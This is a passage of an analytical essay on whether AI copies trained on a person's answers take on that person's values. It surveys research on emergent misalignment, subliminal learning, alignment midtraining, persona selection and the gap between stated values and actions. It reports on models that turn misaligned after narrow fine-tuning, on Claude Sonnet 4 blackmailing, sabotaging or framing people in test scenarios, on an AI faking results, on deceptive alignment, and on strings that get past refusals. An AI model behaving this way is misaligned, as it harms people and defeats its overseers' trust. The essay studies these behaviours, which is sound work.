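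The same is true of a relative's guess, though. Doctors still ask Ines's sister, even though nobody thinks she knows Ines's mind perfectly. The objection is therefore strong against letting a predictor decide, but much weaker against letting the sister consult one. She could ask what the prediction was based on, compare that with what she knew, and reject the prediction if it relied on something Ines had stopped believing.

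The accuracy of such a predictor is still uncertain. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proposers' 2026 reply to critics, still describes it as "envisioned". The paper accepts that some of the criticisms have weight but denies that they are reasons not to develop the predictor. The survey studies give only indirect guidance, because their participants were answering for themselves, in ordinary health, a short time before or after supplying the information, whereas Ines's writing might be ten years old and never mention life support. To test a predictor, researchers could ask people about treatment choices while they could still answer, then compare how well the predictor, their relatives and a model given only their demographics predicted those answers.

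## How trained answers shape a model's judgements on new questions

When a model predicts Ines's wishes about life support from writing that never mentions it, the model has no answer to copy and must extrapolate from her judgements on other questions. Survey studies can show how often a model that imitates a person gets such questions right, but rarely why. Other researchers train a model on answers that fit several different rules, or on answers so narrow that they should affect nothing else, and then ask it about something different.

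### Fitting every example with the wrong rule

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks trained to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second can drive. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no cue to start braking.

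To test this in video games, de Haan and colleagues added a symbol to the screen that showed the player's previous move. In Pong, networks given the symbol predicted moves withheld from training better than networks without it, but scored lower when they played. Other researchers found a similar result in a realistic driving game. Networks given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

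Suppose Ines writes "owner informed" in her notes whenever she has told an owner the truth. A copy trained on the notes could learn to recommend telling the truth when it sees those words. It would match her on every held-back record, since the words appear there too. But it couldn't use them to decide what to recommend for a new owner, because she wouldn't have written them yet. The copy's 195 correct answers out of 200 can't rule out this kind of fault, because the held-back questions share any accidental patterns in the training questions.

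If any of n features could influence the expert, there are 2^n possible accounts of which ones do, or 1,024 for ten features. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any of these accounts, then ask the expert about the situations where the accounts disagree most. Their method is close to that of the imitator that asks for help, and it needed far fewer questions than an older method that consults the expert throughout. More answers of the same kind may not be enough. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which systems learned a reward function from people's comparisons of robot behaviour. In all three tasks, the systems relied on the wrong features even after many comparisons.

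### Which cases seem alike

A copy that ignores accidental features can still go wrong if it groups cases differently from the person. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, study this with a learner that predicts the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. In their simplest case, the learner knows the scores y₀ and y₁ of two actions. The similarity between those two is c_p, the new action's similarity to each of them is c_g, and σ² is the variance. The predicted score is

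$$\hat y = \frac{c_g\,(y_0+y_1)}{\sigma^2+c_p}$$

Suppose Ines gives −2 to lying about a cat's tumour and −1 to lying about a botched operation, where 0 is neutral. Let σ² be 1 and c_p be 0.5. If the nurse's lie to the man with dementia seems very similar to these lies, with c_g at 0.75, the prediction is −1.5. If it seems hardly similar, with c_g at 0.1, the prediction is −0.2. A copy of Ines that used 0.75 would condemn the nurse, while Ines, using 0.1, would hardly mind, even though both gave the first two lies the same scores.

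Wynn and colleagues show that, in this simplified model, the error grows as the learner's similarity judgements depart from the person's. Misjudging how a new case resembles the old ones increases the error more than misjudging how the old ones resemble each other. They then had people rate short descriptions of actions on ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness, and collected similarity judgements from people and several language models. Learners with more human-like similarity judgements learned the ratings faster, chose fewer bad actions while learning, and did better on actions they hadn't tried.

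In one set of simulations, the researchers built the similarities from the moral scores, which gave the best learners much of the answer in advance. The experiments with human judgements are better evidence. They suggest that a language model may extend Ines's verdicts fairly well if its earlier training on human writing taught it which lies people consider alike. But that knowledge would reflect how people in general group lies, so it would not help where Ines groups them differently.

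### Narrow training and broad changes

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks could also make it express a desire to harm people or take over the world. They called this *emergent misalignment*. The training answers contained only code, with no opinions about humanity.

The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction they had associated with honesty in the original model. This lowered the misaligned rate to 20–25%, depending on the method, and raised the honesty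 score above its original level. The narrow training evidently changed the model's behaviour without erasing what it had learned about honesty.

The change varies between questions, and the training answers don't fully determine it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found none that fitted the narrow data equally well and left the model better aligned elsewhere.

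In an important control condition, the model is trained on the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asks for it. This training doesn't make the model broadly misaligned, and developers now use such explicit requests as a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. The result is a problem for the view that answers alone carry values, because the same answers have different effects depending on the questions they follow. A defender of copying can reply that an input-output function includes the question, so a person who supplies insecure code on request is behaving differently from one who inserts it without telling the user.

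Harmless answers can have broad effects too. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states, as the country did in the 1880s. Betley and colleagues call this *weird generalization*. They also trained a model on harmless answers about a person's life that were each true of Adolf Hitler, which led the model to adopt the rest of his character.

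The model's outlook came from the enormous amount that people have written about Hitler. The few biographical details it was trained on only had to identify him, so the result is weaker support than it seems for the view that answers carry values. Hardly anybody has written about Ines. A model trained on her musical tastes and favourite food could at most identify a type of person who shares them, and would then answer questions about lying as that type would.

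Training can also have good effects beyond the subjects it covers. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including tests on subjects outside their training. Training by reward isn't imitation, but the result suggests that good traits can spread from one subject to others.

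### Inferring a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, offer an explanation for these results. They propose that a model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, or *personas*, because predicting text requires some understanding of the people who write it or appear in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, the researchers ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

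The explanation works like the earlier calculation about strict and lenient vets. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. It expects a malicious assistant to put a flaw in half its programs, and a decent one to do so in one program in a hundred. After two flawed programs that nobody asked for, the odds of malice are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.01}\right)^{2}\approx 25$$

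or about 96%. If the user had asked for flawed programs, both kinds of assistant would have supplied them equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 1%. This fits the control condition. But an ideal reasoner would be almost certain of malice after a handful of examples, whereas the fine-tuned Llama still gave misaligned answers less than half the time.

Evidence from inside models also supports this account. Marks and colleagues report that researchers studying emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found a pattern of internal activity they named the "toxic persona". The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. So the narrow training seems to have strengthened a type of character the model had already learned, rather than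 created a new one. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then apologised and reversed itself. Apparently meaningless strings can also make some models comply with requests they normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limits or faults in the network, which cause it to render the character badly. In the same way, an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water might give a fictional chemist the wrong figure. That may be true, but it makes their account hard to refute, because they can count humanlike behaviour as evidence for it and attribute the rest to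 faulty rendering. The account is most convincing where it predicts a result that few people would otherwise expect, such as the effect of asking for insecure code.

They are unsure how complete it is. The network might have goals besides the character's, as in deceptive alignment. If so, the makers of a copy with Ines's character would have to worry about those goals too.

If models do infer characters, a copy can learn more about Ines than her answers state. It may infer from her strictness about tumours and bills that she is honest about money, punctual and perhaps somewhat impatient with excuses. Critics can accept this and still object that these traits come from the model's idea of strict vets, which will be right only where Ines is typical.

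### Traits carried by unrelated text

Another result from 2025 is harder to explain by asking what sort of character would give the answers. Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to a second model through text unrelated to the trait, an effect they call *subliminal learning*. In their best-known example, a model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists develops the same preference, though no reader could infer it from the numbers. This happens when both models began as the same network.

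A tiny network shows how this can happen. Suppose one adjustable parameter, w, affects two outputs. The score for writing a certain number is 3w, and the score for choosing owls is 2w. Two copies of the network start with w at 0. A trainer increases the first copy's owl score to 2 by raising w to 1, which also raises its number score to 3. The trainer then trains the second copy to match that number score, which requires raising w to 1. This raises the second copy's owl score to 2 as well, although its training data never mentioned owls.

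The same thing happens in a large network if the changes are small. Let d be the change that made the first model like owls, and let J describe how its number-writing responds to small changes in the parameters. If the second model starts from the same parameters and takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the first model's, its own change is

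$$s = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,d \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot s = \eta\,\lVert J d\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The second model's step, s, therefore never points away from the first model's change, d, and usually points partly along it. If d was a small training step towards liking owls, then s also increases that liking or leaves it unchanged. The argument fails if the second model began as a different network, because the parameters that affect numbers there may have no effect on its liking for owls, or may affect it in the opposite direction.

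A human brain and a language model don't share a starting point, so a copy that learns to repeat Ines's opening hours can't pick up her views on lying through subliminal learning. It can learn about her values only from what her answers mean, or from patterns a model could in principle detect, such as a turn of phrase common among strict vets. Subliminal learning therefore gives no reason to hope that imitation will transmit a person's values without anyone asking about them.

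Suppose the researcher has only 300 answers from Ines and asks a language model to write 1,500 more in her style to train the copy. If the language model and the copy began as the same network, the copy could pick up some of the language model's traits, even if a careful reader found nothing in the answers that Ines wouldn't say.

### The same answers with different values

The most direct test of whether answers determine values is to train two models on the same answers and see whether their values can still differ. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training models to express cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these preferences might value things that are cheap and easy to find, favour American culture, or simply like cream cheese.

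Before this training, each model went through *midtraining*, an extra stage in which it learned from invented documents about how it was supposed to behave and why. The documents attributed the cheese preferences to affordability for one Llama 3.1-8B model and to a preference for American things for another. Both models then trained on identical cheese conversations. Afterwards the first preferred more affordable art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had read the documents but hadn't trained on the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

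Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and found a weaker effect. They point out that documents praising American culture may make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese. To find out whether the documents change what a model learns from the answers, one has to compare four versions. Suppose that a model with neither kind of training takes the pro-American side 30% of the time, one with only the cheese 35%, one with only the documents 45%, and one with both 60%. The documents then add 25 points with the cheese and 15 without it, so the combined effect is

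$$(60-35)-(45-30)=10$$

percentage points. Baines and colleagues calculated this figure for both values in all six models. Of the twelve results, six were clearly above zero, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral-Nemo showed the largest effect for affordability, 0.199 on a scale where 0.1 is ten points, but almost none for America. Llama showed the largest for America, 0.160, and none for affordability. They trained each version only once, so some of this variation may be chance.

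These results weaken the claim that documents reliably control what a model learns from examples much more than they support the claim that answers determine a model's values. Even if the documents alone made a model pro-American, two models with the same cheese training still ended up with different values.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives a further reason for caution about documents. Baines and colleagues tested whether training on documents about AI behaviour affects how models later behave, and they report that the effects tended to disappear as the models learned to reason. In most settings, documents about misaligned AIs improved behaviour as much as documents about well-behaved ones did. If a model simply adopted the character described in its training documents, the documents about misaligned AIs should have made it behave worse. Earlier work by Tice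 and colleagues found that they did, so the effect of such documents probably depends on the training that follows.

### When a few examples settle the matter

A defender of copying can fairly object that answers about cheese are a poor guide to anyone's values. The answers didn't show which value was behind them because nobody asked a question that would distinguish affordability from patriotism. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when the training includes such questions.

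The researchers invented a world of trading ships in which an AI clerk decides which crew to send on each run. The clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter. Under the charter, the clerk first excludes crews that are unqualified or have already made three runs that week, then chooses the remaining crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who followed one of these two rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions. In the ambiguous version, both rules gave the same answer every time. In the other version, they replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones where the rules disagreed and the clerk followed the rule the documents hadn't taught.

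| Rule taught by the documents | Fine-tuning decisions | Decisions that follow the taught rule |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that midtraining is brittle. But a good imitator should follow the 2% of decisions that favoured the other rule, because no other decisions distinguished the two rules. This is encouraging for someone who wants to copy a person, since 164 well-chosen answers had more influence than a large collection of texts about what the clerk was supposed to value. It supports the earlier suggestion that a researcher should look for questions on which the plausible accounts of Ines differ, and ask her those.

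The same sensitivity is dangerous if the revealing answers are unrepresentative. If the only lie in Marek's records is the one he told the widow, and he told it because he was tired, a copy could mistake his lapse for a policy. When the evidence was mixed, with 10% of the decisions favouring the charter, 10% favouring profit and the rest ambiguous, models adhered less closely to whichever rule they had learned first.

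From examples alone, the models learned much less about rules that the examples didn't cover. In another experiment, the fine-tuning decisions demonstrated only five of the seven charter clauses that can decide a case. Models learned those five whether or not they had read the documents about the charter. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 53% of cases if it had read the documents and in 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions.

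Fine-tuning a model on some rules can even weaken its use of others. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues taught models an invented programming language and then fine-tuned them on programs that used four of its rules. GLM-4.5-Air's use of four other rules, which it had only read about, fell from 74.6% before fine-tuning to 67.8% after 256 examples and 49.6% after 1,024. A copy fine-tuned on Ines's answers about honesty might similarly lose some of what it had learned from her letters about her attitude to animals. Arbitrary punctuation rules are a harsh test, though. Attitudes to honesty and cruelty probably go together in human writing in a way that semicolons and matrix multiplication don't, so a model has more evidence for inferring one attitude from the other.

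Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team had better results with more familiar traits. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on conversations in which the assistant showed certain good traits, then tested the model in situations unlike those in training. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to draw it into a delusion over a long conversation. This fine-tuning improved the model on all four safety tests. Midtraining on documents helped on most of them but was much harder to get right.

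The team also found that a model can learn a wrong rule that fits every example. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so they trained it on conversations in which it did so. Each conversation was sensible, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when someone asked what 1 + 1 was, because the data rarely showed when not to ask. Ines's 2,000 answers have the same gap, because she recommends telling the truth in every one.

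### Answers that come with reasons

A model can also learn to imitate an explanation included in an answer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on good behaviour alone with training on good behaviour accompanied by ethical reasoning. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 conversations in similar situations, selected so that the assistant behaved well in all of them, reduced the rate only to 15%.

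They next generated conversations using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant again behaved well in every example, but this time the rate fell to about 3%. A similar difference appeared when each set had the same number of conversations, so the amount of data doesn't explain it.

The best set of conversations was the least like the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but doesn't have to act. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of conversations that resembled the test, and the model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader assessment. This supports the defenders of copying, because advice about what someone else should do changed the model's own choices in an unfamiliar kind of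 situation, although the answers had to be very good.

It is less clear that the reasons made the difference. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written description of Claude's character. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The earlier drafts were also meant to fit that description, and the rewriting may have improved the verdicts and tone as well as the reasoning.

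Li and colleagues separated the effects of reasons and rules more carefully. They wrote three descriptions of how a model should behave, all with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules to the original five and was the same length as the second. They midtrained and fine-tuned models on each description. In tests with Qwen2.5-32B, the model trained on bare rules misread them to justify harmful acts in 20% of cases. Adding detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations reduced it to 2%. Both detailed rules and explanations also reduced misbehaviour overall.

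A copy trained on Ines's reasoning as well as her verdicts, much as Dewey proposed, would still imitate her, since her explanations are answers too. The experiments on reasons are therefore much stronger evidence against copying verdicts alone than against copying people. Marek is a harder case, because he may not know why he would lie to the widow. If he attributes the lie to kindness when it really comes from a childhood taboo, a copy trained on his explanation will recommend lying to the old man with the show dog, whereas Marek himself will recommend telling the truth.

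## Whether a model acts on the values it states

Marek may misjudge his own conduct, as other people do. Since the 1930s, psychologists and sociologists have compared what people say they would do with what they do, and have often found a large gap. A copy that learns only from what people say may therefore reproduce the values they profess and miss the ones that govern their choices. The actions a model picks can also differ from the verdicts it gives.

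### Letters and visits

Between 1930 and 1932, when prejudice against Asians was widespread in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the country with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels, motorists' camps, restaurants and cafés, and only one turned them away. Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

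The comparison is rough. Nearly half the establishments didn't reply, and the owner who answered the letter may not have been the clerk who greeted the couple. The letter also asked about a race, whereas the clerk met two particular people travelling with an American academic. Even so, *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) calls the study relatively robust, though impossible to replicate today.

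Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that people commonly misread LaPiere's study as showing a gap between attitudes and behaviour. In their view, a true attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, so the gap was between the owners' attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. This is close to the surface-account of valuing. But it makes the visit the better evidence by definition, and an owner who wanted to refuse but hated scenes surely had some attitude that the visit didn't reveal.

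A model trained on the 128 replies would have learned to give acceptance a probability of at most 8%, so its loss on each visit that ended in acceptance would be at least 2.5. A model trained on the visits could reach an average loss of about 0.03. A perfect copy of an owner would refuse by letter and accept at the desk, because the owner's input-output function covers both situations. LaPiere's result is therefore a serious objection to copies trained only on questionnaires, but not to perfect copies.

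### Six mice and a button

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) made a better-controlled comparison of what people say they would do and what they do. In a laboratory, 192 students were each shown an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student, tested alone, that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and said what they would do. Of these readers, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of the students in the laboratory did not press it.

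The students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas, most of them about harming one person to save several. Among those who only read about the button, each extra unit of approval for such sacrifices was associated with 2.14 times the odds of choosing to press it. Among those in the laboratory, the figure was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that answers to hypothetical dilemmas don't predict real decisions.

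That claim is stronger than their figures support. The test statistic they report for the laboratory implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, so the true factor could be as large as it was among the readers. They also calculate that the data are 5.6 times as likely if there is no link as under their alternative hypothesis, but that alternative gave much weight to very large effects, which tilts the comparison toward "no link". The ratings did predict some of the laboratory results, since students who approved of sacrificing one for many doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable.

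It is also unclear how real the choice seemed to the students. Afterwards, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no mouse would be shocked, although leaving out the 12 who had been certain didn't change the results. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that earlier studies had already compared real and imaginary dilemmas of this kind. Bialek and colleagues (2019) reject the suggestion that imaginary dilemmas reveal little.

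The direction of the gap varies as well. LaPiere's owners treated the couple better than their letters implied. In an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, cited by Bostyn and colleagues, people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. A researcher therefore can't correct a copy's answers by assuming that people always act a little worse, or a little better, than they say, and would need records of what the person did. Copies based on two-hour interviews poorly predicted how people would divide five dollars, which suggests that such interviews may not be a substitute for those records.

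### Explanations that may be guesses

Asking people for their reasons may not close the gap, because people may not know them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Someone can be unaware of a thing that influenced them, unaware that they responded to it, or aware of both but not of the connection. When people explain their behaviour anyway, they rely on general theories about what causes what, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in the LessWrong post *The limits of introspection*. *Self-Knowledge*, a later review by Wilson and Dunn, includes attitudes among the parts of the mind that people often can't consciously access.

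Other psychologists dispute the conclusion. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, cites Nisbett and Wilson's debate with Ericsson and Simon to show how polarised views on introspection had become. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly couldn't report, and a reanalysis of one supporting experiment found that its participants had some access to those processes. The safer conclusion is that people can report their reasons in some circumstances but not in others.

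A copy's explanation is therefore one more answer, and it may express the person's theory about themselves. A copy of Marek that also learned from enough of his verdicts might predict him better than he can predict himself.

Some people may prefer a copy that acts on the values a person professes. If Ines believes in being patient with junior colleagues but snaps at them when she is tired, the practice where she works would rather have a patient copy. Building one is sensible, but it would copy her ideals, which she might readily admit she doesn't live up to.

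### Asking a model and watching it choose

Researchers can ask a model about its values and give it choices far more often than they could a person. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries with 11 subjects, such as religion and work, to make 132 scenarios, and tested seven models on 56 human values in each. They asked the models how far they agreed with each value, and separately asked them to choose between an action that expressed it and one that went against it. In a scenario about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power but chose the action that expressed it.

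An F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, measured how closely each model's choices matched the values it stated. GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent model, averaging 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the least, averaging 0.18. Agreement also varied by country, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 0.67 on scenarios set in the United States and 0.47 on those set in the Philippines.

These scores make the gap look larger than it is. GPT-4o-mini's statements and choices conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 comparisons, or about 15%. F1 gives no credit for cases where the model endorsed a value and chose the action that expressed it, because Shen and colleagues counted rejection as the positive result. If the model rejected both the value and the action in *a* cases, then

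$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + 1{,}144} = 0.564$$

and *a* is about 740, which leaves about 5,500 cases in which it endorsed both. On these figures, Cohen's kappa is about 0.47. That is well above chance, and well short of what one would expect if the stated value determined the choice.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, found less agreement using a different method. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each of 1,040 yes-or-no questions into ten detailed dilemmas, and used 3,000 of these. In one, an AI system learns that another AI has been faking results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Claude labelled each of the two possible actions with the values behind it, drawn from a list of 16. Whenever a model picked an action, the values behind it took points from the values behind the other, as a winning chess player takes rating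 points from the loser. The totals ranked the values by the priority the model gave them in its choices.

Chiu and colleagues got a stated ranking by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs of named values. Both models placed privacy 14th in this ranking, but first in their choices in the dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, so the models' statements were no guide to their choices in these dilemmas. The negative correlations don't show that the models preferred the opposite of what they said, because with only 16 values, the correlation between two unrelated rankings will often be that far from zero.

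Wording had some effect. Chiu and colleagues asked the direct question in five ways, and Claude's rankings agreed less across the five wordings (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement) than its choices did across five subject areas (0.76). For GPT-4o the figures were closer, at 0.63 and 0.69. Adding definitions of the values made almost no difference. Perfect agreement was unlikely because one wording asked what the model does "in practice", which calls for a prediction about its conduct. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies how the way of asking affects the gap, draws on the same dilemmas.

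A model's choices can differ from its stated values without contradicting them. Suppose it gives truthfulness a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 2. Asked which matters more, it correctly says truthfulness. But if most of the dilemmas set a serious breach of privacy, counted as two units, against a small untruth, counted as one, privacy wins those dilemmas by 4 to 3. The model then usually chooses privacy because more of it is at stake. Chiu and colleagues would need to vary the stakes to rule this out.

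The rankings seem to measure something about the models, because they helped predict risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate safety test. The rankings also distinguished between models that might give similar answers about ethics. In one dilemma, an AI that grades creative writing finds a hidden plea for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to alert a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose only to grade the essay.

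Neither study required a model to act. A model that picked "report the student" from two written options was answering a hypothetical question, as were the 83 students who only read about the mice. The blackmail and sabotage tests on Claude Sonnet 4 are closer to the laboratory experiment, because the model had to carry out the act within an invented situation. It sometimes did, although it would presumably have condemned blackmail if asked.

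### The dispute over value misspecification

If a model can know the right answer and still not act on it, its good answers to moral questions may be worth less than they seem. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) began a long dispute over how much they are worth. It addresses Yudkowsky, Soares and others associated with MIRI, who had long warned that human values are complex and that an AI with a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated the danger with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron and left out everything else he cared about.

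Barnett distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, providing a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad, and caring about the good ones. He agrees that MIRI always expected understanding to be easy and caring to be hard. But he argues that MIRI also expected the usable function to be hard, and that GPT-4 nearly provides one, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. An AI that understood values but lied or stayed silent would not provide such a function. Barnett claims only that this part of the problem turned out to be easier than expected, not that GPT-4 cares about the answers.

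Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. The complexity of values matters, he argued, because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which would need bearings but was never impossible for lack of good ones.

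One participant restated Barnett's case in terms of information, and Barnett accepted the summary. Describing human values used to take an enormous message, the participant said, but now a few lines of code can tell a machine to ask GPT what is good. A critic answered that a few lines could also tell it to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered. Defenders of Barnett thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can read the whole plan and answer thousands of questions about it. Those differences do make it practical to consult the model, but they don't give the machine a reason to follow its advice.

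Soares had a different objection, which was that it is hard to find a description of what is good that still works when something powerful searches for the outcome that fits it best. He said that knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is the easy part. Suppose a copy of Ines judges plans correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, and in the remaining case mistakes a terrible plan for a superb one. Someone who shows it ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of including such a plan. A machine that searches a million plans with the same copy will find about a hundred of them, and will probably choose one because the copy rates them so highly.

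Barnett thought this standard too high, since ordinary people would also fail it. He asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that people could manage but models couldn't by 2028. Soares agreed that people can't directly supply a description fit for a superintelligence, but said careful people could do it indirectly. As a tangential test, he suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next models to come up with an indirect answer, such as having the machines work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

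Part of the disagreement is about the word "values". As one commenter noticed, Barnett uses it for what people say when asked, while MIRI uses it for something closer to what they would conclude after much more thought. A model trained on answers can supply the first, but it can supply the second only if it can also predict how people's views would change. A perfect copy of Marek, for example, could predict how a month among bereaved pet owners would change his views.

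Another commenter explained why better models might not help with preferences. The more a model knows, the fewer bits it takes to specify any goal in terms of that knowledge, including a wrong one. Suppose a crude model needs 100 bits to specify "what is good for Ines" and 90 to specify "what Ines will approve of". A better model might need only 20 and 10. The gap is still 10 bits, so a simplicity prior still favours the wrong goal by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. These figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so the argument shows only that good moral answers needn't make good motives more likely.

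Later evidence supports Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and being moved. The Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial data behaved worse without losing what it had learned about honesty. Chiu and colleagues' results are also a problem for Barnett, because the usable function ranks privacy first or 14th depending on how someone consults it. He could reply that he wants it to judge outcomes, not the names of values, and the models were more consistent when they judged concrete cases.

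Some evidence suggests that a model's moral answers are connected to its motives. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on good ethical advice also improved its conduct in the blackmail tests. This is the expected result if a model infers a character from its training, as the persona selection model proposes, because people who give such advice are less likely to blackmail anyone. None of this evidence comes from a system powerful enough to test Soares's worry about searching through a million plans.

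### What would show that a verdict guides action

In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. What would we observe differently if it had its own preferences? The question is fair to both sides, and the case of the copy of Ines that lied about the lost blood sample and then condemned such lies is one way to make it concrete.

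A researcher could begin by asking the copy to judge someone else's letter, advise a colleague who has to write a similar one, and then write and send one itself. The cases have to include a reason to lie. If only ten letters in 100 do and the rest concern routine appointments, a copy that lies in all ten is still honest 90% of the time.

Even if a copy's letters were consistent with its verdict on lying, that alone wouldn't show that the verdict guides the letters. A copy that agrees with whoever is writing to it may tell a colleague who obviously disapproves of lying that it is wrong, then tell the truth to an owner who begs for it. Its words and conduct match because both depend on what each person wants.

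To separate these explanations, the researcher could find a pattern of activity inside the model that differs between honest and dishonest replies, then weaken it while the copy works. If the copy starts both approving of lies and writing them, while its spelling and veterinary advice stay the same, its verdicts and its letters probably depend on a shared representation of honesty. If only its verdicts change, whatever produces them doesn't control what it writes in its letters. The experiment with Llama is partial evidence for a shared representation, since strengthening the honesty pattern improved both the model's honesty score and its answers to other questions. But the pattern might represent something broader, such as caution, and the researchers measured only the model's answers, not its actions.

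Tests should also vary how much a model loses by acting on its verdict. Being honest can make a model fail its assigned task, though it has no salary to lose. The invented figures below show how often Ines and two copies tell an owner about a mistake.

| What the truth would cost the practice | Ines | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| A complaint | 96% | 95% | 60% |
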